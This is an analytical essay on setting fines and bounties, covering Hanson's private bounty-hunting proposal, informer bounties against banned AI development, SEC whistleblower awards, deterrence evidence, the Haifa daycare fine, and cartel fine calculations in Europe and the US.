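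The public still needs to know the probability of detection to set the fine, and Hanson suggests an unusual way to estimate it in the slides. Everyone keeps private records for perhaps ten years. Occasionally, the state picks one region in a hundred at random and cuts its residents' privacy to the lowest level so that investigators can read their records. If investigators prove 40 offences per thousand people there and 10 per thousand elsewhere, the usual chance of being caught is about one in four. Hanson would use betting markets to predict this ratio for each region. Like random inspections, the method would count offences that nobody had noticed. But it would greatly reduce people's privacy, and it depends on offenders keeping honest records of their crimes.

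### Why the fine should be larger than the bounty

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the fine should be much larger than the bounty. If anyone can become a hunter, hunters will keep joining until they spend about as much on each conviction as the bounty pays. Each offence then costs society the harm it does plus the hunting it attracts. If B is the bounty, the hunting costs pB per offence on average, and the fine that covers both is:

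f = h / p + B

This is the earlier formula for enforcement costs, with the bounty as the cost of imposing each fine. That formula left out the cost of searching for offenders, but bounty hunters, unlike a public agency, search more when there are more offenders.

Suppose a violation does $5 million of harm, and a $5 million bounty is enough for hunters to catch half the violators. The fine should be $15 million, because each violation does $5 million of direct harm and uses up $2.5 million of hunters' time and equipment, and only half the violators are caught. If catching half of them instead takes a $50 million bounty, the fine rises to $60 million and each violation uses up $25 million in hunting. It might then be better to legalise the act and accept the $5 million of harm. Hanson makes an exception for acts that would become much more common if they were legal.

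A large gap between fine and bounty gives hunters and offenders a reason to settle in secret. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a hunter finds a lab training a dangerous AI model, an offence with a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. If the lab pays the hunter $15 million for silence, the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty and the lab saves $35 million. If every case ended this way, offenders would pay less than a third of the intended fine.

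Hanson sees several obstacles to such deals. Another hunter may find the same evidence, so one hunter's silence may be worth little. The hunter may be bluffing, or recording the conversation to use in court. A hunter who has taken the money can also demand more later. Hanson would still ban the deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers.

The ban would stop hunters from helping to prevent crime. A hunter who saw someone preparing an offence could not sell the insurer a warning, and would do best to wait and collect the bounty. Hanson accepts this loss because he expects insurers to watch their own clients. In an earlier post, *Expand Bounty Hunting*, he said that keeping the fine and the bounty close together avoids many problems, although a higher fine and a lower bounty deter crime more cheaply. A bounty larger than the fine would be worse than a smaller one, because a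 client could commit an offence, let a friendly hunter prove it, and share the profit.

Offenders who quickly turn themselves in pay a lower fine, because the public pays no bounty and the chance of catching them is high. In the $15 million example, B falls to zero and p rises to almost 1, so the fine falls to about $5 million, which equals the harm. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay $7.5 million, so confessing is cheaper, as in the theory of self-reporting. But hunters earn money only from offenders who do not confess. If nearly everyone confessed, hunters would leave the business, and offenders would then have less reason to confess.

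### Too much hunting

In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) respond to Becker and Stigler's proposal to let whoever convicts an offender keep the whole fine. Their main objection, which concerns Becker's own argument for large fines, is that a public agency can set a large fine and still hire few inspectors, but a large fine will lead private enforcers who keep it to search harder.

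The fine in the earlier example was $250 million, for $5 million of harm with a 2% chance of detection. If hunters kept the fine, they would have reason to spend up to $250 million on each conviction. If this raised the chance of detection to 20%, companies would expect to pay $50 million, ten times the harm. Companies would then give up many activities that were worth more than the harm they caused, and society would also pay for the extra hunting.

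Hunters also duplicate one another's work. Landes and Posner compare them to trucks on a narrow road, whose drivers ignore the delays they cause others. One hunter may investigate a company for months before a rival hears about it and files the case first. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson proposes giving one firm the exclusive right to prosecute once its odds of success in a betting market are high enough. This would prevent duplicate court cases, but several firms could still pay for the same investigation before one wins that right.

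Landes and Posner also considered taxing hunters, which has the same effect as setting the bounty below the fine. They saw that this would encourage bribery, the problem that later led Hanson to propose banning private deals. The public therefore has to choose between a bounty close to the fine, which leads to too much hunting, and a much lower one, which creates a strong temptation to settle secretly. I think Hanson is right to prefer the lower bounty, because the state can at least punish secret deals, whereas a high bounty pays people to hunt too much.

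Hunters might also accuse innocent people. Landes and Posner thought this would seldom pay, since it usually costs more to prove something false than something true, and they saw no good reason to expect more abuse from private enforcers than from the police. Their argument is less reassuring when bounties are very large. If faking evidence cost $500,000 and fooled a court one time in ten, a hunter would lose $400,000 on average with a $1 million bounty, but make $4.5 million with a $50 million bounty. Hanson says courts should stay sceptical, but he also suggests that competition among hunters might make it safe to use fewer juries and lower standards of proof, which would make faking evidence more profitable.

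Another difficulty is that most laws forbid some harmless acts. Landes and Posner give the example of air traffic controllers who let airlines break excessively strict rules on the distance between planes. A public agency can ignore such violations, but hunters will prosecute any violation they can profit from. Hanson counts equal enforcement as an advantage because officials could no longer spare their friends, but that is true only if legislators write the laws precisely.

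### Informers inside an AI company

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* applies the scheme to a ban on developing more powerful AI models. Whoever first exposed a violation would collect the bounty, and insurers would audit AI companies to avoid paying fines. *The Goal* proposes bounties only against threats of extinction, on the grounds that they are too strong for everyday offences.

The site's most interesting argument is about secrecy. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* points out that a large illegal project needs many people, and that any of them could collect a bounty by informing on the rest. If each of n people independently has a probability q of informing, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one informs is therefore:

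1 − (1 − q)^n

| People who could inform | Each has a 1% chance of informing | Each has a 3% chance of informing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A group of 100 would have to hold each member's chance of informing to about 0.1% to keep the chance that anyone informs below 10%. If every tip led to a conviction, a 63% chance that someone informs would reduce the fine to about 1.6 times the harm, compared with 5 times when the chance of detection is 20%.

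The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to inform. But colleagues often share the same loyalties, own stock in the same company and fear the same retaliation. Suppose that in half of all projects nobody would ever inform, and in the other half each person has a 2% chance of informing. The average is still 1%, but the chance that someone in a project of 100 informs is 43%, not 63%.

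A company can also reduce the number of people who know enough to inform. If only five of the 100 have evidence that would convince a court, and each has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is only about 5%. The company might pay those five unusually well, or leave more of the work to AI systems, which a bounty would not motivate.

Bounties could also help detection by making each person's decision to report depend on what they expect others to do. Only the first informer gets paid, so an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to report the project has a reason to report it first. A rumour could therefore lead someone to report the project even if everyone in the group had meant to keep quiet.

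The site also presents it as an advantage that offenders can inform on themselves and collect their own bounty, since this gives them a way out. Landes and Posner show the danger with a thief who steals $10 and has a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine. The expected fine is $10, equal to the amount stolen. But if the thief can always confess just before capture and collect the fine as a reward, he loses only the $10 he returns. With a 1% chance of capture, that averages 10 cents per theft. Hanson's version avoids this by paying no bounty for a confession. An offender could still ask a friend to report the crime and share the bounty, but in the $15 million example that would recover only $5 million, so confessing openly would be cheaper.

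### Smaller fines and optional insurance

Extinction Bounties prefers a $1 million fine, which does not follow the formula, although *The Goal* still describes fines that match the expected harm. Dropping the formula has some advantages for an outright ban, because nobody has to estimate a tiny chance of extinction and the ban does not have to let a developer buy permission by paying for the harm.

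Whether a $1 million fine would be enough to deter depends on who pays. It could ruin an engineer, but a developer worth $500 billion could easily pay $100 million for 100 engineers. The threat becomes serious if hunters can bring a new case every day. At $1 million per person per day, a project with 100 people would owe $36.5 billion a year.

Hanson's insurance requirement would ensure that hunters were paid. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* leans towards making insurance optional, with jail for offenders who run out of money. Prison may deter well-paid engineers, but it does not pay hunters, so the state would have to fund the bounties itself or accept that hunters would mostly pursue people with savings.

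The offence is the vaguest part of the proposal. *The Goal* would leave the definition of banned work "a little fuzzy", allowing existing models but probably not the training of more powerful ones. The site acknowledges that large fines and unclear rules could frighten researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. Landes and Posner's point about harmless violations applies especially here, since a hunter would have no reason to overlook a borderline safety experiment.

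### The SEC's whistleblower awards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on trading stocks and other investments, has paid informers since 2011. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), awards must total between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects. The penalty is therefore at least 3.3 times the award, which fits Hanson's example of a fine more than three times the bounty.

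The agency pays more for important information, for help with the investigation, and for reporting the problem inside the company first. It pays less to people who delayed reporting or took part in the offence. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. These rules address the concern that an informer will let a fraud grow to earn a larger bounty.

| Fiscal year | Total awards | Number of awards |
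|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 |

The 2024 figures come from the law firm Phillips & Cohen, which adds that two people shared about $98 million of that year's total. A few large cases can therefore change the totals a great deal. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports the increase for 2026, but Smoak still thinks the agency has become stingier. Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers and therefore has an interest in larger awards.

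The programme shows that large rewards attract many weak claims. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. It refused awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Public staff have to sort through these claims, whereas Hanson's hunters would pay for their own cases. But a false tip to the SEC can lead to a trial only if the agency finds it convincing.

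Extinction Bounties is wrong to take the SEC's awards as proof that even the best-hidden conspiracies reliably leak, because conspiracies that never leaked produce no awards. The number of awards is also a poor measure of how many frauds the programme deters.

Informers also depend on the agency to bring a case. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money it obtained to about $1.1 billion. Hanson's hunters could bring cases that an agency had ignored. His insurers would also solve the problem of awards that go unpaid because the agency has not collected any money. In 2025, one SEC informer earned an award for substantially advancing an investigation but received nothing at the time for this reason.

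Even so, the SEC's approach looks like the better starting point for AI. Employees have much of the evidence about what happens inside a developer, and the state can pay them for it without handing prosecutions to private hunters or making everyone buy insurance. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, an informer would receive $300,000 from a single $1 million fine, which might not make up for a lost career. The reward would rise to $30 million if the state fined 100 people $1 million each.

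## How people and companies respond to fines

Paying informers raises the chance of detection, which under the formula has the same effect as a larger fine. Becker's argument for large, rare fines relies on substituting one for the other, which works only if offenders respond to both changes in the same way.

### Certainty and severity

Most research on crime suggests that harsher penalties don't make up for a low chance of detection. Durlauf and Nagin, an economist and a criminologist, find very substantial evidence that making punishment more certain deters crime, but little evidence that making it more severe adds much. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. However, Nagin's 2013 review of the evidence, which the institute quotes, found that deterrent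 effects "range from none to seemingly very large".

Nagin explains in *Deterrence* that recent reviews support the claim that people respond mainly to the certainty of apprehension. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which doubling the chance that someone notices a violation has the same effect as doubling the chance that the state collects the fine. If Nagin is right, doubling the chance that someone notices will usually deter more people.

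One possible reason is that people who get caught lose more than the fine. Suppose that a violator has a 10% chance of paying a $1,000 fine, and that anyone who gets caught also loses $1,000 through legal fees and embarrassment. If the state halves the chance of detection and doubles the fine, the expected fine is still $100, but the expected loss from fees and embarrassment falls from $100 to $50, so more people will break the law. This is consistent with the formula because the fees and embarrassment are losses to society too, so each violation now costs society $50 less.

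The formula does fail if offenders ignore small chances altogether. No fine, however large, will deter someone who treats a 2% chance as zero.

Much of the evidence on severity concerns prison, where a harsher penalty means extra years at the end of a sentence. Someone who thinks little about the distant future may hardly care whether a sentence is 10 years or 15. The effect of a larger fine is immediate, so severity could matter more for fines than for prison. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught rose. Drivers with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights than other drivers but responded just as strongly to the fine.

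A master's thesis by Wieclawski (2025) reports that most studies of crime data find that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity, while the few experiments generally find that the size of the fine matters more. Standard theory predicts the experimental result, because risk-averse people dislike a small chance of a large loss. The results may differ because experimenters can tell people the exact chance of a fine, while offenders usually have to guess it. If so, a regulator that relies on rare fines should at least publicise how often it imposes them.

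### Pollution fines at paper mills

Companies have lawyers and accountants to work out what a violation might cost, so they might follow the theory more closely than burglars do. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied large American pulp and paper mills. These mills measure and report their own discharges into rivers, so regulators usually know about violations, and the main uncertainty is whether the regulators will impose a fine. Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

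The fine on one mill took no money from the others, so it presumably worked by changing what their managers expected the regulator to do. This suggests that regulators should publicise fines, but it is weak evidence for or against Becker's policy, because the mills' violations were already on record.

Fines can also make companies do more than the law requires. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that many mills already within their limits cut their discharges further after regulators fined other mills. A mill cannot control its discharges perfectly, so it may leave a safety margin. The extra reduction is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it costs.

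Evidence from other industries is less clear. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Regular inspections, together with advice or cooperation, looked promising, but combinations of several measures had the most consistent effect. A regulator that raised fines and stopped inspecting would be moving away from the best-supported approach.

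A very large fine can also change how a company raises money. *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012) models companies that borrow to pay for equipment. Suppose a company evades a rule, has a 20% chance of inspection, and would go bankrupt if fined. Borrowing another $1 million at 10% adds $100,000 in interest. But the company will pay that interest only if it escapes inspection, so the expected cost is $80,000, and it borrows too much. Lenders cannot tell which companies are breaking the rule, so they charge all of them more. In the model, the best policy is moderate fines with frequent inspections when enforcement is cheap, and severe fines with few inspections when it is expensive.

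### The fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty.

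For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who came at least 10 minutes late. The centres added it to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

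| Period | Late arrivals per week, average of six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, average of four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| All 12 weeks of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. It rose at all six of them.

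Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. One is that parents had worried that a centre might do something drastic, such as expel a child, if they were late too often. When the centre announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do. The other is that parents had seen a teacher's waiting as a favour and did not want to take advantage of it. After the fine, they saw it as a service they could buy as often as they liked. Both explanations are consistent with lateness staying high after the fine ended, but the second also assumes that people keep treating something as a service after the charge is removed.

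The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, doubted the data, objecting that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a 10-shekel fine, and rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the families who were already late most often increased their lateness the most. The second study strengthens the result, though a replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

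The opposite happened in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which in January 2013 began fining parents who collected children late from its 32 leisure centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents about the fine and explained it by describing the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

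The threat of exclusion meant that parents could not assume a fine was the worst that could happen, which fits the first explanation of the Haifa result. But the town introduced all these features together, so nobody can tell which mattered. It also had no comparison group of centres without the fine.

Fines may therefore backfire mainly when they are small and people take them as the full price of a violation. Karing, Finetti and Kuloszewski (2024) say there is limited real-world evidence that incentives reduce people's own motivation and worsen their behaviour once the incentives are withdrawn.

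### When more violations are efficient

Under the formula, more lateness does not by itself mean that the Haifa fine failed. If a late pick-up did 10 shekels of harm, a parent who paid the fine gained more from the extra time than others lost. Some parents may previously have rushed to the centre out of guilt when waiting for them would have been only a small inconvenience to the teacher.

The fine may have been about right if the harm is measured by the price of child care. Babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely arrived more than half an hour late, so a sitter would have charged at most about 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini also point out that when one parent is already late, a second late parent adds almost nothing to the cost, because the same teacher can wait with both children.

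But the daycare owner kept the fine, and the teachers received no extra pay for waiting. A teacher who had to collect her own children might have lost much more than a babysitter's wage. If a delay cost her 30 shekels and was worth 15 to the parent, it caused a net loss of 15 shekels. The lateness after the fine ended is harder to defend, because parents then paid nothing for the extra time and used it more than ever.

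A fine that replaces guilt has to deter people as much as the guilt did, or violations will rise. Suppose a parent's guilt about being late deters them as much as a 20-shekel fine would. A 10-shekel fine that removes the guilt would then lead to more lateness than no fine. A fine equal to the full harm would still give the parent the right incentive. Underestimating the harm is therefore more dangerous for a regulator when the fine replaces guilt. An engineer who would have refused to skip a safety test may agree to it once the company has budgeted for the fine.

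### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions*, the law professor Robert Cooter (1984) distinguished a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something it forbids. A price should equal the harm, while a sanction should be well above it so that nearly everyone obeys. Cooter advised treating a fine as a price when officials can measure harm more easily than they can define proper conduct, and as a sanction when proper conduct is easier to define.

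Suppose a chemical company has to inspect its tanks every month, and each missed inspection does $50,000 of expected harm. If the company is certain to pay a price of $50,000 for missing an inspection, it will skip one whenever that saves more than $50,000. A sanction of $1 million would make it inspect unless skipping saved more than that. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* describes this as a sudden jump in costs when someone enters the forbidden zone. The jump makes the exact size of the sanction less important, since a company that inspects to avoid a $1 million sanction would also inspect to avoid a $2 million one.

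Craswell, drawing on Cooter, adds that a sanction could in theory be infinite without making anyone too careful, if the standard is correct and courts never make mistakes. A legislature would then need only a rough idea of the harm and the probability of detection. But if a careful company might still have to pay, each increase in the sanction gives it more reason to be cautious, and eventually it will be too cautious.

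Fines that act as prices work better when obeying the law costs some companies far more than others, because those with very high costs can pay the fine instead. In *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, Hylton (2018) links Becker's preference for harm-based penalties to the expansion of criminal law beyond offences such as murder and theft into business practices, many of which have benefits.

Some duties for AI developers fit Cooter's description of a sanction, and others fit a price.

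| Duty | Which is easier to determine | Suitable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious incident within three days | Proper conduct | Sanction well above the gain from silence |
| Keep complete records of what AI agents do | Proper conduct | Sanction well above the gain from destroying them |
| Limit customers' losses from an agent's mistakes | Harm | Price equal to the losses, divided by the chance of having to pay |
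| Limit the risk of catastrophe | Neither | Sanctions for skipping specific precautions, and a price for the remaining risk |

Nobody can measure how much harm one late incident report does, but a regulator can easily check whether it arrived on time. If not reporting an incident would save a developer $5 million by avoiding bad publicity, and the chance of discovery is 20%, any sanction above $25 million will make a risk-neutral developer report it. A $50 million sanction leaves room for error in these estimates.

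When an AI agent books the wrong flights or deletes customers' files, a court can add up the losses, but the best way to prevent such mistakes may change every few months. Charging the developer for those losses lets it decide how much testing is worthwhile.

A large sanction would be a poor way to enforce a vague duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent misuse. Suppose the sanction is $500 million, and $10 million of extra paperwork would cut by three percentage points the chance that a court finds the developer careless. The paperwork would reduce the expected sanction by $15 million, so the developer would do it even if it prevented only $1 million of harm. Legislators who want to use sanctions should first turn the vague duty into specific ones, such as running a particular test or letting outside inspectors see the results.

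Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions is less helpful for the remaining risk of catastrophe. Weil prefers strict liability, which works as a price, because nobody yet knows what proper conduct is. That is a good reason not to rely on sanctions alone, but setting a price requires an estimate of the harm, which is no easier to make.

### Whether jurors raise penalties when detection is unlikely

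Even if the formula gives the right penalty, people may not want to apply it. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, recruited 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona. Each read three personal injury cases, including one about a child who swallowed allergy pills from a bottle whose cap was falsely labelled childproof. In every case, a jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensatory damages, and the company had annual profits of about $150 million. Participants chose the punitive damages.

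The researchers told participants how often companies ended up compensating victims in similar situations. Each participant saw three cases, in which the chance of compensation was 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. The instructions said that punitive damages were meant both to punish and to deter. Under the formula, punitive damages should equal $200,000 divided by that chance, minus the $200,000 already awarded.

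| Chance that the company has to pay | Average punitive damages chosen | Punitive damages under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $894,000 | $19.8 million |
| 1 in 10 | $973,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,000 | $800,000 |

The participants chose about the same award whatever the chance of detection. Awards were slightly lower when detection was less likely, the opposite of what the formula requires, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the chance was 1 in 5, the average award was slightly higher than the formula requires, but when it was 1 in 100, the average was less than a twentieth of the required amount. The researchers averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous ones would not dominate.

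These people may not have seen why the probability of detection mattered. A second study therefore surveyed 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where deterrence theory is part of the required courses. In one question, the tax authority had few agents in Utah and wanted to make up for this with higher penalties there than in California. In another, a judge cancelled $300,000 of punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue and receive compensation. Three-quarters of the students opposed the tax policy, and 84% opposed the judge's decision.

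Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have disliked treating people in two states differently and might have accepted higher penalties nationwide. The first study also did not test an explicit instruction to multiply, which Polinsky and Shavell have proposed for real juries. Exxon paid for that study, though the researchers say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

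Schkade and colleagues think people set punitive damages mainly according to how outraged they are. They cite earlier experiments by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov, in which a penalty would either lead a company to make its products safer or lead it to stop selling a product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people, including judges, chose the same penalty in both cases.

Weil's proposal would require a jury to divide the expected harm from a catastrophe by the chance of a near miss. This is a serious problem, because jurors who ignored a printed probability in a simple case are unlikely to make that adjustment unprompted. A judge could do the arithmetic after the jury had estimated each number, or a legislature could write a multiplier into the law. Schkade and colleagues suggest giving more of these decisions to regulatory agencies, which are less exposed to public opinion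 than juries.

Legislators who adopted the formula openly might face similar resistance from voters. They would probably find it easier to defend higher penalties for hiding evidence. Schkade and colleagues suspect that stealth makes people angrier, and if so, people would favor the larger fines that the formula produces in these cases. An agency that wanted larger fines because it had too few inspectors could expect much less sympathy.

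### Managers who do not pay the fine

The manager who decides to skip a safety test may gain from the risk while bearing little of the fine. Suppose that a manager at a company worth $500 billion will lose a $1 million bonus if a safety test delays a release. Skipping the test gives the company a 20% chance of a $25 million fine, an expected loss of $5 million. If the manager owns $20 million of the company's shares, the fine would reduce their value by about $1,000, so the manager's expected loss is only $200. The fine therefore gives the manager almost no reason to run the test.

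Raising the fine to $250 million would raise the manager's expected loss only to $2,000. The larger fine would work better if it led the board to change how it pays managers. The board could hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if the company had to pay a fine. To outweigh the $1 million bonus at a 20% chance of detection, the board would have to hold back more than $5 million and be able to cancel it even after the manager left.

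Shareholders will not always insist on this. They may not know which tests managers skip, and $25 million is a tiny part of a $500 billion company. The law could fine managers personally, but it would also have to stop the company from reimbursing them. A manager usually has much more of their wealth at stake than a shareholder who owns many companies, so managers who faced large personal fines whenever a system did harm might reject releases that were well worth the risk. This is another reason to punish managers only for specific violations, such as falsifying a test result, and to make the company pay for the harm.

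## How actual fines compare with the formula

Peru's competition authority divides a cartel's illegal profits by an estimate of the chance of detection. Few other authorities do anything so explicit, and legislators seldom explain what chance of detection they had in mind when they chose a maximum fine. But the formula also works in reverse. Multiplying a fine by p gives the largest harm it can match:

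h = p × f

If the maximum fine is $1 million and half of all violators pay it, the fine can match the formula only for violations that do up to $500,000 of harm. A company that gains $600,000 from a violation will still go ahead, even if the violation does $50 million of harm.

### What a cartel fine has to cover

Cartels make a good test because economists have estimates of both the harm and the chance of detection. In *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* (1983), Landes worked out which harm to count. In his example, a cartel raises its price, and the customers who still buy pay an extra $100 in total. Other customers stop buying and lose $50 of value that nobody else gains. Society loses only the $50, since the cartel receives the $100. But a $50 fine would not deter companies that make $100 by breaking the law. The fine has to be $150, the total harm to everyone outside the cartel.

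A fine of $150 does not deter agreements that do more good than harm. Landes describes companies that pump oil from the same underground pool. Each ignores the costs its pumping imposes on the others, so together they pump too much. If an agreement to pump less overcharged customers by $100 and cut the companies' costs by $51, they would gain $151, which is more than the fine, so they would go ahead. If it cut their costs by only $49, the fine would exceed their gain and they would give up the agreement, as they should, because the savings would be smaller than the $50 loss.

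Landes then supposes that the authorities convict one cartel in three and spend $10 on each case. He adds the $10 to the harm before dividing, which gives a fine of $480. Polinsky and Shavell's later formula adds the $10 after dividing, because the state spends it only on the cartels it prosecutes, and gives a fine of $460.

### How Europe and the United States fine cartels

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, does not estimate the harm or the chance of detection. Under guidelines it issued in 2006, it sets each company's fine as follows:

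1. Find the company's sales of the cartel's product in Europe, normally in its last full year in the cartel.
2. Take a percentage of those sales, up to 30%, depending on how serious the violation was.
3. Multiply the result by the number of years the company took part.
4. Add an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, however short the cartel was.
5. Raise the total for companies that led the cartel, obstructed the investigation or had broken the law before, and lower it for those that played a minor part.
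6. If necessary, raise it again for a company with very large sales of other products, or to exceed what the company gained.
7. Cut the fine to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year if it is higher than that.
8. Reduce it for companies that confessed. The first to confess usually pays nothing.

If a company sold €100 million of the product in each of six years and the Commission uses 18% for both percentages, the fine before adjustments is €126 million.

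Sales roughly stand in for harm, because a cartel that sells more for longer usually does more damage. The calculation leaves out the chance of detection, but the entry fee partly makes up for this. At a 15% annual chance of detection, the formula gives a fine of 6.7 times the harm for a cartel that stops after one year and 2.2 times for one that runs for six. With the entry fee, the actual fine is 36% of sales for the one-year cartel and 21% for the six-year cartel, so the shorter cartel pays a higher rate, as it would under the formula, but the gap is too small.

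American judges start from 20% of the company's sales in the affected market over the life of the cartel. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, estimated that price-fixers gain about 10% of the selling price on average. It chose 20% because customers lose more than the cartel gains, and because a fixed percentage saves courts from measuring the loss in each case. The judge then multiplies this base fine by a number between 0.75 and 4, which is higher if senior managers took part or the company obstructed justice, and lower if the company reported itself. For the company in the example, the base fine would be €120 million and the final fine between €90 million and €480 million.

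If 20% of sales is a fair estimate of the harm, a multiplier of 4 is right when the chance of detection is 25%, and a multiplier of 0.75 is always too low. But American companies also face lawsuits from their customers, who can claim treble damages, or three times their loss. A company that paid the highest fine and full treble damages would pay roughly seven times the harm, which is enough if the chance of detection is 14%. Many customers settle for less, though, and those who stopped buying because of the higher price rarely recover anything. In Landes's example, treble damages would therefore come to $300, not $450. Executives are also deterred by the threat of up to 10 years in prison for price-fixing.

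### Whether European fines are too low

In *Fines Against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), Emmanuel Combe and Constance Monnier compared the fines in 64 European cartel cases with the companies' gains and concluded that the fines were generally too low to deter. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (2015), by Marie-Laure Allain, Marcel Boyer, Rachidi Kotchoni and Jean-Pierre Ponssard, finds instead that the European Commission's recent fines were often large enough.

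Combe and Monnier disagree with Allain and colleagues mainly about how to use the chance of detection. Combe and Monnier compare the fine with the cartel's total gain divided by the chance of detection. Allain and colleagues treat a cartel as a group of companies that decide repeatedly whether to carry on. Each year they do, the companies again risk a fine for everything the cartel has done so far. The members also have to stop one another from secretly cutting prices, and a fine that makes the cartel less profitable makes this harder.

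The table shows how much the two approaches can differ for the company with €100 million of annual sales. It uses the harm to customers who kept buying and a 15% chance of detection.

| Overcharge as a share of sales | Harm over six years | Fine needed if 15% is the chance over the cartel's whole life | Fine needed if 15% is the chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €30 million | €200 million | €66 million |
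| 10% | €60 million | €400 million | €132 million |
| 20% | €120 million | €800 million | €264 million |

The Commission's €126 million fine is too low in every row if the 15% chance of detection covers the cartel's whole life. If the 15% is an annual chance, the fine is nearly twice what is needed for a 5% overcharge, about right for 10%, and less than half of what is needed for 20%.

Allain and colleagues have the better argument about timing, since the usual estimates of the chance of detection, 10% to 20%, are annual. But those estimates are probably upper bounds. If the true chance were 5% a year, the fine for a 10% overcharge would have to be about €360 million. European fines therefore look adequate only if overcharges are modest and few cartels escape detection entirely.

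The 10% cap can also keep a fine below the harm when a company sells little besides the cartel's product. If the company's worldwide turnover were €110 million, its fine could not exceed €11 million, less than a fifth of the €60 million of harm from a 10% overcharge. A larger fine might bankrupt it, which is one reason for the cap. European customers can also sue for their losses, but they cannot claim treble damages.

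### Bedbugs and the single-digit limit

American judges have discussed the formula most directly in cases about punitive damages. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a brother and sister sued over bedbug bites they got at a Motel 6 in Chicago. Two years before their stay, the motel had refused an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. Staff told guests that the insects were ticks, and they rented the pair a room that the motel's records listed as unfit to rent until treated. The jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

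Richard Posner, Landes's co-author on private enforcement and by then a federal appeals judge, wrote the opinion upholding the award. He explained that if wrongdoers are caught only half the time, they should pay twice as much when they are caught. By hiding the infestation, the motel had kept renting rooms and made lawsuits less likely. Each guest's total award was 38 times the compensation, which would be the right amount if about one bitten guest in 38 sued and won. But neither he nor the jury estimated that chance. Posner suspected that the jurors had given each guest $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms.

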